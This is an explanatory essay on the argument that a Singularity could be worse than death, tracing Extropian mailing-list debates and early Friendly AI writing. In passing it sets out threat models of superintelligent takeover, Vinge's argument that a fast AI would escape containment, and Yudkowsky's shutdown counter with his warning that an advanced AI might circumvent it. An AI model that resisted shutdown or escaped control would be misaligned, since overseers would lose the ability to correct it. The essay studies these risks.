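# The Singularity as an outcome worse than death: the argument and the early futurist debate

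## What does it mean to say that the Singularity could be worse than death?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more intelligent than humans begin to drive progress. Those who expect it say that humans cannot forecast what happens afterward. Discussion of its dangers has mostly concerned human extinction, but from the early 1990s some futurists also raised the possibility that a machine intelligence with the wrong goals could keep people alive, or create new minds, in conditions worse than death. This claim combines a forecast about technology with a judgement about value, and a reader can accept one without the other.

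### The vocabulary and the people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traces the word "Singularity" to a 1958 tribute in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical change accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how this might happen. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge developed the idea in an influential 1993 essay. What Good called an "ultraintelligent machine" is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human in practically every field.

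An upload is a human mind copied into a computer and run there. Bostrom describes three stages: scanning a brain in sufficient detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan and combining that with computational models of each type of neuron, and running the result on a powerful computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Transhumanists, who favour using technology to exceed the present limits of human biology, disagree about whether the upload would be conscious and whether the original person would survive the transfer. Uploads matter here because they would be software, which an operator can copy, store, restart and speed up in ways that are impossible with a body.

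Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, coined the term "Friendly AI" for an AI designed to have goals that are good for humanity. An AI without such goals is "unfriendly", whether it is hostile to people or indifferent to them. In 2002, Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" for a risk that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second part of that definition includes futures in which people survive.

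The people who debated these questions belonged to a small set of overlapping groups, most of them online. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Its mailing list, the Extropians list, introduced many people to transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s. Yudkowsky, who wrote on that list, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. In the early 2000s he also ran a second mailing list, SL4, named after the highest "shock level" on his scale for ideas about the future. In 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson, another Extropian regular, began writing on the blog Overcoming Bias, and the community site LessWrong grew out of it in 2009. These groups did not share a single view of the Singularity. More's principles for the Extropians included "dynamic optimism", and Bostrom reports that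 some transhumanists thought a sudden transformation by AI was likely while others expected that it would never happen.

### Where zero lies

A person's condition is worse than death if they would have reason to exchange it for not existing. "Worse than extinction" describes a whole future whose total value is lower than that of a future with no minds in it. The first does not imply the second, since a prisoner tortured for decades may be in a condition worse than death while the rest of the world flourishes.

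Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, distinguish death from worse outcomes using a grid of scope and severity adapted from Bostrom. For a single person, a stolen car is endurable, death is terminal, and long torture followed by death is "hellish". For everyone at once, the corresponding examples are a thinning ozone layer, extinction and a global hellscape. Bostrom's 2013 chart had a column for hellish severity but no concrete examples in it, which Sotala and Gloor added. They use the term suffering risk, or s-risk, for a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far.

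Calling an outcome worse than death compares two lives a person could have, one that stops now and one that continues. If the extra years would add more bad than good, the longer life is worse. Such a ranking treats non-existence as the zero point, but zero here means only that continuing would make the life neither better nor worse. The comparison therefore works even though a dead person has no level of welfare, not even zero.

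Two classic views of death bear on when a life becomes worse than death. Epicurus held that good and bad consist in sensation and that the dead have none, so death is nothing to the person who has died. On this view, any stretch of life with more pain than pleasure is worse than being dead. Thomas Nagel, in his 1970 essay "Death", replied that death harms people by depriving them of the goods they would otherwise have had, whether or not they feel the loss. The size of the harm depends on the life they would have had, so someone who would have had forty years of agony may lose nothing by dying. Nagel also thought that experience has a positive worth of its own, apart from its contents, so a life can hold more bad than good and still be worth having. A life therefore has to be worse on his view than on Epicurus's before death is preferable, but his account still allows that a bad enough condition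 could be worse than death.

A similar disagreement exists about humanity as a whole. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows, and compares them to dying and being dead. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in the process. Further-loss views also count the lost value of the future that never happens. The choice between these views affects how much worse extinction is than a flourishing future. It does not change the ranking of extinction above a future of misery, because a future of misery also lacks the flourishing and adds suffering. A third group, the pro-extinctionists, holds that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, so for them even an ordinary human future can be worse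 than extinction.

### A simple sum

The plainest way to put a number on a future is to multiply three quantities:

value = welfare per year × years × number of minds

Suppose that a year in full health counts as +1. A thousand people who each live for 100 years at +0.5 produce a total of 0.5 × 100 × 1,000 = +50,000. At −0.5 they produce −50,000, and an empty world produces 0. For one person, whether death would be better depends partly on the order of events. If someone lives 40 years at +0.8 and then 100 at −0.5, the whole life totals 32 − 50 = −18. At age 40, though, the past is fixed and the choice concerns only the remaining −50. A person can therefore have had a good life so far and still face a future worse than death.

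Futures that contain both happy and miserable people are harder to judge. Sotala and Gloor use an even simpler count, in which a predominantly happy life scores +1, never existing scores 0 and a predominantly unhappy life scores −1. An outcome is then worse than nobody existing when the unhappy outnumber the happy. If intensity also counts, a miserable minority can make the total negative. Suppose 900 people live for 100 years at +0.5 and 100 people live for the same time at −5. The first group contributes +45,000 and the second −50,000, so the total is −5,000 although nine in ten people have good lives. The result also depends on the period counted. Sotala and Gloor distinguish a "net suffering outcome", in which the unhappy outnumber the happy at some point in time, from a "pan-generational" one, in which they do so across all the lives that will ever be lived. A classical utilitarian,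 who adds up happiness and suffering as equal and opposite quantities, might accept the first if it led to a larger number of happy lives later, but would never accept the second.

Philosophers dispute whether harms to different people add up in this way. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, defends adding them with the spectrum argument. The argument starts with one person being tortured. If the pain is made imperceptibly milder but inflicted on 100,000 times as many people, things seem to have become worse. The step is repeated until each victim suffers no more than a speck of dust in the eye. If every step makes things worse, and if "worse than" is transitive, meaning that it carries over from one step to the next, then some enormous number of dust specks is worse than the torture. Avoiding this conclusion requires denying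 one of those two premises. One reader of the post denied the first, arguing that pains differ in kind and that no number of small discomforts amounts to agony, just as a trillion low-frequency radio waves cannot displace an electron that a single gamma ray can. Sotala and Gloor list among common intuitions about suffering the related view that no amount of happiness can counterbalance torture.

The dispute matters mainly for futures that mix good and bad lives. Someone who denies that many small pains can outweigh a large one can still judge a future in which every mind is in agony to be worse than extinction, because each person there would be better off not existing. That judgment doesn't require adding up pain across people. If someone thinks that no amount of good can make up for torture, they will count more futures as worse than extinction than a person who simply adds up the good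 and the bad.

### Evidence that some conditions fall below zero

Health economists have used negative numbers of this kind for decades. NICE, which assesses treatments for the English health service, uses a scale on which 0 stands for being dead and 1 for perfect health, as its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains. Analysts apply the sum above to patients by combining these values with length of life to get quality-adjusted life years. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire describes a person's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression.

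The values come from members of the public. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports interviews with 1,200 adults using a method called the time trade-off. For a health state that a respondent prefers to being dead, the interviewer finds how many healthy years the respondent considers as good as ten years in that state. If the answer is eight, the state has a value of 0.8. This comparison cannot produce a negative value, so for a state that seems worse than being dead, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before it. The respondent then compares *x* healthy years with ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state. If the two options seem equally good, then *x* = 10 + 10*v*, where *v* is the value of the state, so *v* = (*x* − 10)/10. A respondent who considers five healthy years as good as the longer option gives the state a value of −0.5.

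On the resulting scale, the worst state, with the most severe problems in all five areas, has a value of −0.567, close to the −0.594 of the older British scale, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. This corresponds to giving up more than half of ten healthy years to avoid spending the next ten in that state. Nobody can give up more than all ten healthy years, so no answer can fall below −1, however terrible the state. The method can therefore show that people place some conditions below zero, but it cannot measure how far below −1 a condition might fall, and the −5 in the example above is supposition.

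*EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied the new values to 7,169 adults in a 2017 national health survey and found that 1.2% were in health states that scored below zero. The survey covered only private households, so it left out people in care homes. The scores reflect what the public thinks of these states, so they are not evidence that the people in them would rather be dead.

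Where people place the zero point also depends on the context they are given. Kinchin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does context matter?*, asked 5,371 adults in Australia, Ireland and the United Kingdom to choose between pairs of health states and immediate death. Among the Australians, 15.5% of the possible states came out worse than dead when the question gave no context. The proportion rose to 32.5% when respondents had to imagine a terminal illness with three months to live and limited support.

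Between July 2015 and March 2016, Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern asked 180 seriously ill patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania to rate conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". Slightly more than half rated bowel and bladder incontinence worse than death, as The Penn Gazette reported, and a similar majority said the same of depending on a breathing machine. Most patients rated being unable to get out of bed, constant confusion, a feeding tube and needing care at all times as either worse than death or "neither better nor worse than death", but none of these was rated worse than death by a majority. Sotala and Gloor cite the survey in support of their argument, but they mistakenly list confinement to bed and the feeding tube among the conditions that most patients thought worse than death.

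Rubin advises against taking the answers literally. In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the same university, she gives three reasons. First, people who consider one impairment in isolation tend to exaggerate how much it would affect their whole life. Second, most of the patients were not in the conditions they were rating, and people are poor at predicting their own feelings. Third, people often adapt to things they once thought they could not bear. Later interviews by Catherine Auriemma, a physician at the same hospital, suggest why patients rate some states as worse than death. According to the summary of her results in SAGE Palliative Medicine (2022), the features of such states that 29 older adults with serious illnesses mentioned most often were being a burden to loved ones and losing human connection.

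People's choices are stronger evidence than their ratings. Several countries permit voluntary euthanasia, and Sotala and Gloor treat the decisions of those who use it as empirical confirmation that some states are worse than death, at least in the judgement of the people who choose to die. Overall, the evidence is fairly strong that many people, on reflection, consider some conditions worse than death, but weak on exactly where the threshold lies. The conditions in these studies are far milder than torture with no prospect of release.

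### The argument in five steps

With that much in place, the case for a Singularity worse than death runs as follows.

1. Some conditions are worse, for the person in them, than not existing.
2. A superintelligence could keep minds in existence and control what they experience.
3. It could remove what ordinarily brings suffering to an end: the victim's death, exhaustion, and the tormentor's own mortality.
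4. Nothing guarantees that a superintelligence's goals would exclude putting minds in such conditions.
5. A Singularity could therefore leave people in a condition worse than death.

The second step assumes a great deal about technology. A superintelligence might keep human bodies alive by medical means, or it might run uploads. Uploads can suffer only if simulated brains have experiences, whatever the programs output. If they do, the years in the sum are years as the mind experiences them, so a mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a thousand years in one calendar year.

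The third step distinguishes the scenario from historical cruelty. In the past, suffering under torture was limited because victims died, lost consciousness or grew numb, and because torturers aged and regimes fell. Epicurus took comfort in such limits, teaching that acute pain is short and long pain is bearable. A machine in full control of an upload could restore it from a stored copy after each death and remove both the numbness and the capacity to adapt that made Rubin cautious about her patients' answers. The machine itself would not age. "Forever" would still be an exaggeration, since computers use energy and supplies of energy run out, but that physical limit might be very far off. The step also assumes that no rival or human opponent could intervene.

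Someone who believes that great intelligence brings benevolence will reject the fourth step. Even if the step is correct, the fact that nothing rules out a goal is no reason to expect a machine to have it. Sotala and Gloor observe that earlier writers mostly imagined a machine that is indifferent to human survival and kills people as a side effect of some other project. This is the most familiar picture of an unfriendly AI, and such a machine has no evident motive to keep anyone alive in misery. An advocate of the argument therefore needs to explain how a badly chosen goal would lead to suffering minds. Later writers proposed several mechanisms, including the near miss, in which an AI's goals come close to human values but are wrong in some respect that matters.

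The conclusion concerns one or more people, so it does not establish that the future would be worse than extinction. That would require misery that outweighs everything else in the future, or misery of a kind that nothing can outweigh. The conclusion is also only that the outcome is possible. The five steps would hold equally well whether its chance were one in three or one in a trillion, because a premise of the form "nothing guarantees" would be true in either case.

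## Who first raised the possibility, and what did the Extropians make of it?

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) suggested that the Singularity might bring something worse than extinction. He thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of an intelligence explosion. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

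### What Vinge feared

Before describing the danger, Vinge argues that people could neither prevent the Singularity nor contain what it produced. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a government that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. To show why containment would fail, he asks readers to imagine being held prisoner in their own homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find a way to escape. Programmers might instead build rules into the machine's mind, but he argues that rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competition would favour machines without them.

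Vinge then asks how bad the world after the Singularity could be, and answers "pretty bad". The human race might die out. Yet "physical extinction may not be the scariest possibility", and to explain why, he points to the different ways people relate to animals. He does not spell out the comparison, but people keep some animals because they are useful, and breed them to suit that use. A superintelligence might likewise have uses for minds of roughly human ability, such as controlling devices or running as background processes inside a larger mind. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, but so single-minded that in 1993 they would have been put in a mental hospital. None of them need be flesh and blood, Vinge adds, but they might be the closest thing to a human being in the new world.

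Vinge describes servitude, along with minds cut down to fit a job. He doesn't mention torture, and nobody in his account sets out to hurt anyone. He also leaves open whether these minds would have reason to prefer not existing. A mind that took satisfaction in its one task might have a life worth living, but one that kept ordinary human desires and had no means of pursuing them might not. Part of what frightens Vinge seems to be that such creatures would be humanity's nearest heirs, however they felt about their lives. A reader who cares only about welfare could therefore find his scenario less alarming than extinction, if the minds were content. Later writers discussed in more detail whether digital workers would be content.

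Vinge also considered gentler outcomes. He thought people could still influence the initial conditions, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. In the best case he could imagine, humans become their own successors and are kind to those who choose to stay as they are. Even then, he thought, a mind that lived forever without growing would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person after a few thousand years.

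### Tormenting machines in fiction, and machines that raise the dead

Fiction had depicted torture by machines long before. In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a military computer called AM has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has kept alive for more than a century to torment. When four of them manage to die, AM turns the last into a creature that cannot kill itself. *Manacle Forged Minds*, a scholarly article on computers in science fiction, places the story among Faustian legends about people who trespass on the powers of God. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, an all-powerful computer refuses to let anyone die because it has orders to protect humans from harm. Williams wrote the novel in 1994 but did not publish it until 2002, so it is unlikely to have influenced the debates of the 1990s. Other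 writers speculated that machines might bring back the dead. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested in *Mind Children* (1988) that future minds could recreate past people by simulating them. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler argued that life in the last moments of a collapsing universe would have enough computing power to resurrect everyone who had ever lived. He called this final state the Omega Point, and told Prisco (2002) in an interview that his theory would be false if the expansion of the universe kept accelerating forever.

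Some Extropians objected to arguments that relied on stories. *Re: Wertheim on extropians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a post to the list, quotes a message in which the writer Damien Broderick complained about critics of uploading who rested their case on a piece of fiction. He said such a quotation proves only that authors are good at catching the fears and prejudices of their audience. This is a fair point about evidence. Ellison gives AM a motive, hatred of the people who made it, but a story cannot show that a real machine would have the same motive.

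### Powers, chickens and spare atoms

The Extropians took their word for a superintelligent being, "Power", from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). The novel's villain is the Blight, a malign Power of the kind the characters call a Perversion. List members who had read the book therefore already knew an example of a superintelligence that was worse than indifferent. But when they discussed how real Powers might behave, they mostly asked whether a Power would see any point in keeping humans alive.

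In December 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, argued that the arrival of Powers would not reduce the value of human lives, since the meaning of life should not depend on the observer. Damien Sullivan, posting as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), asked in *Re: Singularity-worship* whose valuation Yudkowsky meant. Sullivan would value his own life as highly as before, but he asked what a Power would think it was worth. "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me," he wrote. This is close to Vinge's comparison with animals. Sullivan drew no conclusion about suffering, although one could be drawn from his example, because people confine chickens by the billion without bearing them any ill will.

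Two years later, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed Vinge's Singularity on the list for two weeks in September, and Vinge took part. Robin Hanson estimated that even if computers came to dominate the economy and their total power kept growing at its then-current rate, output might double only every two years or so, which might be too slow for the change Vinge described. Hal Finney, a programmer, questioned the claim that nobody could foresee how superhuman minds would behave. He noted that butterflies understand nothing of human society but avoid large animals, including people, and that lice and cockroaches have thrived in human company. He suggested that humans might likewise be able to predict a few simple things about their successors. Vinge replied that his idea left the form of the post-human world entirely open, and he ranked the routes by which superhuman intelligence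 might arrive.

In these exchanges, none of the three returned to the possibility that Vinge had called scarier than extinction. Hanson complained that discussions of the Singularity tended to break up into lists of possibilities, with no single view getting enough critical analysis for anyone to make progress.

On the day Hanson and Finney began, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he had once been sure the Powers would be ethical and that he would therefore survive. He was still sure of their ethics, but he now thought an ethical Power might take people apart for spare atoms simply because that was efficient. He was willing to accept that his only reward might be a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the entire human race.

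Yudkowsky presented himself as accepting every possibility, including the darkest, but he considered only two: "either we'll be upgraded, or we'll die". He reasoned that all earlier generations had died, so dying would be no special tragedy. He could therefore support the Singularity almost regardless of the odds, and he said his commitment would hardly change if the probabilities varied between 0% and 90%. This consolation would not apply to a third outcome, in which people were neither upgraded nor allowed to die, because no earlier generation has been through that.

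Members of the list faced the same issue in a more practical form when they considered cryonics, which means freezing people at death in the hope that someone will later revive them. A frozen person depends entirely on whoever does the reviving. One contributor recommended freezing in *Re: Uploading* (1997) on the grounds that it turns out worse than the alternative in very few scenarios, which implies that it does in some. A regular on the list who called himself den Otter did not acknowledge even that risk. He said in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that he had signed up for cryonics because there was nothing to lose.

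### Den Otter's case for delay

Den Otter was also Yudkowsky's most persistent opponent. In the same message he argued that a machine superintelligence might kill everyone, and that it would be safer to wait until humans could upgrade themselves. He proposed a "Singularity Club" whose members would acquire wealth, keep watch on one another, and all upload at the same time.

The argument resumed in March 1999. Yudkowsky now put humanity's chance of survival at 30% or less. He thought the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself into a Power was 2020, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Nanotechnology in this debate meant machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. The extreme danger was "grey goo", a swarm of such machines that consumes everything it reaches. Yudkowsky wrote that, under that threat, nobody could be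 picky about what kind of Singularity they got.

Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied that people had to be picky. He considered any Power other than oneself an unacceptable threat, whether it had started out as a machine or a person, because humans could not predict what it would do and would be completely at its mercy. He would rather have no Singularity than live under "posthuman Gods", and he thought a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay it until he could become a Power himself. He suggested settling on Mars to escape a war in the meantime.

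Finney's point about insects had already cast some doubt on the claim that a Power would be completely unpredictable, but den Otter's argument depends only on people being unable to resist one. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, raised a more practical objection. He called the plan unworkable because the first uploads would be expensive, and den Otter agreed that they would be expensive.

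### Yudkowsky's case for speed

Yudkowsky (1999), replying to den Otter later the same morning, argued that if AI Powers were hostile, Powers that began as humans would almost certainly be hostile too, so only the first person to become one would benefit. Den Otter's chance of being that person started at one in six billion and could not exceed one in a hundred, and everyone who reasoned as he did would be sabotaging everyone else. If AI Powers were friendly, they would upgrade people gently, and nobody would need to be first. An AI could also become a Power much earlier than an upload could, and delay made a war that would kill everyone much more likely. Yudkowsky concluded that, almost regardless of how likely an AI was to be hostile, creating an AI Power as fast as possible gave a person the best absolute chance of getting what they wanted.

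This argument depends only on the chance of success, which is reasonable if all failures are equally bad. If grey goo would certainly kill you and a hostile Power would do no worse, you lose nothing by gambling on the Power. The argument is weaker if a hostile Power might keep you alive in misery, because you would then be choosing between a probable death and a gamble that could end in something worse. You might still take the gamble, but you would first need some idea of how likely that outcome was and how bad, so "almost regardless" would no longer be justified. The same possibility counts against den Otter's plan, because if uploaded humans fight for supremacy, the losers will be at the mercy of a winner who may have human grudges.

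Neither man made this point in March. They came closest in August, in a thread that compared AI with intelligence amplification, or upgrading humans. In *Re: IA vs. AI*, Den Otter (1999) wrote that all other disasters were "peanuts" next to a malevolent superintelligence, because it would kill everyone, while most people would probably survive a nuclear war. He compared the AI route to a machine that kills its user nine times out of ten and otherwise provides total bliss, so the worst result in his example was death.

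Yudkowsky (1999) answered that he saw little difference between vaporizing the Earth and toasting it to charcoal. He then mentioned something worse, a Perversion or other malevolent Power that did "true evil on an intergalactic scale". He wrote that he cared about this, but not much, because the possibility was small and, if it could happen, it had undoubtedly happened already, so humans would not make much difference by causing it again. He did not see why den Otter should care about it at all.

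Yudkowsky didn't say what "true evil" would consist of, so it is unclear whether he was thinking of suffering, but his reasons for setting it aside are poor either way. His claim that it must already have happened assumes that other civilisations came first, which he was 95% sure of, while den Otter thought that humans might be the first. Even if such evil already existed elsewhere, the victims of a new malevolent Power would suffer just as much. Den Otter, who cared most about his own survival, had an obvious reason to worry because he might be one of them. Yudkowsky gave no argument for thinking the possibility small. He professed almost complete ignorance on the broader question of whether a superintelligence would be benevolent, putting the chance at 50% and adding that on some days it was 10% and on others 70%.

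His priorities at the time help explain why he spent so little effort on the matter. He wrote that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived. He wanted to serve whatever was objectively good, if anything was, and thought a superintelligence would be better than he was at discovering it. He later changed his mind about building an AI Power as quickly as possible.

In the same thread, den Otter suggested that after uploading he would run slowed-down copies of himself, try different settings on them, and then delete them or merge with them. He added that he might be able to "surgically" remove the test copies' free will. This idea is closer to Vinge's fear than anything den Otter wrote about hostile machines. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed, but neither of them asked what a copy would experience if an experiment on it went wrong.

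### Hideous suffering, and the scale that nobody applied

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, reopened the dispute on 12 March 2000 by proposing a "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator who runs a computer network. This AI would follow a stable set of instructions, including letting den Otter and everyone else upload and upgrade themselves while preventing them from harming others. Den Otter (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, compared a superhuman AI to a genie that could grant a thousand wishes or "send you straight to Hell". He may have meant hell literally, or he may have meant death, since his next words were "Russian roulette".

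Den Otter also asked who would monitor the Sysop. Yudkowsky had considered letting the programmers override it, but he thought the public anxiety this would cause was more dangerous than having no override. He believed that if the Sysop did not turn on people in its first few hours, they would be safe forever. Den Otter replied on 15 March that a few hours might be thousands or even millions of years from the machine's point of view, long enough for it to change beyond recognition. Three days later he suggested building several Powers that would vote on each decision, like the multiple computers on a passenger jet. Yudkowsky dismissed this. He argued that a designer could do anything with one mind that he could do with a group. If endless misery is possible, den Otter's suggestion deserves more attention than it received, because a rival Power is one of the few things that could stop it.

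Den Otter came closest to stating the possibility outright in his message of 18 March. He argued that suicide is stupid, especially for a Power, which could simply make itself happy. He allowed one exception, saying that killing oneself would be logical if one knew, beyond all reasonable doubt, that the alternative was permanent or indefinite "hideous suffering". "Now how likely is *that*?" he asked, and moved on to another subject. Yudkowsky (2000), in a reply that evening, called the remark nonsense. He objected that den Otter had mistaken his own preferences for logic, but did not discuss how likely such suffering was.

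On 24 March den Otter wrote down the scale that the argument requires, with suffering at −1, pleasure at 1, and the absence of emotions, as in death, at 0. Sotala and Gloor used nearly the same scale seventeen years later. Den Otter, however, used it to argue that a superintelligence would choose to feel pleasure. When he discussed the odds of the AI route in the same message, he considered only survival. He accepted Yudkowsky's estimate of a 10% to 70% chance of success, and said that a patient facing an operation with those odds would want a cryonics team standing by.

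Yudkowsky's calculation likewise gave no outcome a value below zero. It distinguished between degrees of success but counted every failure as zero. He gave AI a 10% to 70% chance of yielding 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with, and uploading a 0.0000001% to 0.1% chance of yielding 10⁵⁶. If particles were all that mattered, these figures would favour uploading, because even its lowest chance is worth 10⁴⁷ particles on average, while AI is worth at most 0.7 × 10⁴⁷. His conclusion therefore relied on a separate claim, that a thousand times as much mass does not provide a thousand times as much fun.

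### How common was the idea?

A few keyword searches of the Extropians archive for explicit mentions of torment or fates worse than death found no message from the 1990s predicting that a superintelligence would torment people. The closest match was Den Otter's remark of March 2000, in which he raised the possibility only to doubt it. Some other posts contain parts of the idea. In *Singularity Mind-Benders*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked whether there was any way to oppose a Power that was running a simulation of you, but he was concerned that it would know your plans in advance. Den Otter wrote in March 2000 that a Mind that wanted to wipe out humanity for its own sake could do so more conveniently in a simulation. If simulated people can feel, such a Mind would be creating victims on purpose, but he offered the remark as a reason to think that it would not bother with the real humanity.

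Den Otter's silence is more informative than most. He was trying to persuade people to delay the Singularity, and a threat worse than death would have strengthened his case. He also knew the idea, having written about indefinite suffering and ranked it as worse than death. He never used it against Yudkowsky in these messages, which suggests that he did not take it seriously as a forecast.

A keyword search can't support a similar conclusion about the whole list, because it misses anyone who expressed the fear in other words, perhaps by writing about slavery, zoos or the Blight. To estimate how many contributors held the view, someone would have to read a random sample of threads, and even that would describe only the people who posted. The movement's founder had made optimism one of its principles, so members who expected endless misery may have been reluctant to say so there, and the people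 most frightened by the idea may never have joined.

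## What did the people who set out to build a Friendly AI think the worst case was?

In 1998 Yudkowsky imagined an ethical Power taking people apart for spare atoms. Over the next decade he stopped assuming that a superintelligence would be ethical. He came to expect that one with carelessly chosen goals would kill everyone for their atoms, without bearing anyone ill will.

### The argument from indifference

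Yudkowsky put the argument briefly in 2016, in a list of statements that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. As Caplan (2016) quotes him, a machine that only wants to make paperclips does not hate you, but it could make paperclips from your atoms, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, and a very intelligent machine could pursue almost any end.
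2. Most possible ends have no place for people. A machine might aim to make paperclips, prove a theorem or increase a number in its own memory.
3. Nearly all such ends are easier to achieve with more matter and energy.
4. Human bodies, and the planet that supports them, consist of matter that the machine could use for something else.
5. A machine powerful enough to take that matter would take it, and people would die as a side effect.

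Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but he found the rest of Yudkowsky's first step too full of jargon for him to tell whether he accepted it.

A small calculation shows why the argument implies death rather than torment. Suppose a machine scores one point for each one-gram paperclip and can turn any matter into paperclips. Keeping a 70-kilogram person alive means giving up at least 70,000 points, and more once the machine sets aside food, air and warmth. The loss is much the same whether the person is happy or in agony, and neither condition earns points, so the machine has no reason to prefer one to the other. It would torture someone for its own sake only if its goal also awarded points for suffering, and those points exceeded the ones it gave up. Very few possible goals refer to what minds experience at all.

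The argument doesn't rule out the case in which suffering minds are useful. A machine might run them as workers regardless of how they feel, much as Vinge suggested in his comparison with animals. Engineers also don't pick at random from all possible goals. People who build a machine to serve other people will probably try to mention people in its instructions.

Yudkowsky thought that such attempts would usually miss their target. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives two examples. If users press a reward button whenever an AI pleases them, the AI may end up filling the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward. If programmers train an AI to make humans smile, it may fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In both examples the designers wanted the AI to please people, but it acquired a goal that it could satisfy without them.

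### A total loss, and a counter to prevent it

Three years earlier, the Singularity Institute had published Yudkowsky's first long treatment of the problem, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). *Creating Friendly AI* says that failure would have arbitrarily large negative consequences, which would grow the further one looked into the future. Taken literally, this allows for outcomes far worse than extinction. But it says the same of the benefits of success and sums up the stakes as the future of humanity, so Yudkowsky may have meant only that a longer future is a larger thing to lose. Later in the book, he calls an unfriendly AI of more than human intelligence a "total loss for humanity", probably even if its makers have locked it in a basement with no internet access. A total loss leaves nothing, which corresponds to zero on the scale that den Otter had written down the year before.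 Yudkowsky mentions "gruesome consequences" in the same passage but treats them as a topic for the theory of the Singularity and does not describe them there.

He also gave a reason to distrust stories about malicious machines. He suggested that people imagine AIs as enemies, allies or comrades because humans evolved social instincts, and he headed one section of the book "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". If he was right, a machine designed from scratch would not resent its makers or enjoy their pain unless the design included those reactions. This removes the motive that Ellison gave to AM, though a designer could still put something similar in by mistake.

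The book's practical safeguards are meant to stop an AI before it becomes too powerful to correct. Yudkowsky worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI that rewrites its own code improves suddenly. He proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the AI pauses so that its programmers can catch up. Even a primitive system could have a counter that triggers this pause. If the AI normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day, then 50,000 improvements without a programmer's approval should make it stop improving and call for help. If it reaches 51,000 anyway, it should save its state and shut down. For some systems, he also suggested an emergency shutdown at 51,050 that does not depend on the AI's cooperation. He wanted the program to check the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

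A pause of this kind would help against any sort of failure, whether the AI was about to kill people or torment them, but it has the same weakness in both cases. Yudkowsky pointed out that a sufficiently advanced AI would notice the shutdown feature, so beyond a certain point the safeguard works only if the AI itself sees it as serving its goals, and an AI whose goals had already gone wrong might not.

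### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

While Yudkowsky was asking how to build a safe machine, Bostrom was listing the ways humanity's future could go wrong. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he divided the disasters into four classes and used "posthumanity" to mean a condition beyond the present limits of human nature.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster | A badly programmed superintelligence annihilates humankind |
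| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | A world government permanently halts progress |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | A flawed superintelligence takes over and carries out its faulty goals |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value | Evolution erodes humanity's core values |

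Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks. In his example of a bang, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He lists the bangs roughly in order of probability and puts this one fourth of eleven, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation in which humanity might be living. Under shrieks, he gives the flawed superintelligence one sentence. He does not explain what would make faulty goals produce a shriek instead of a bang, or say that anyone would suffer.

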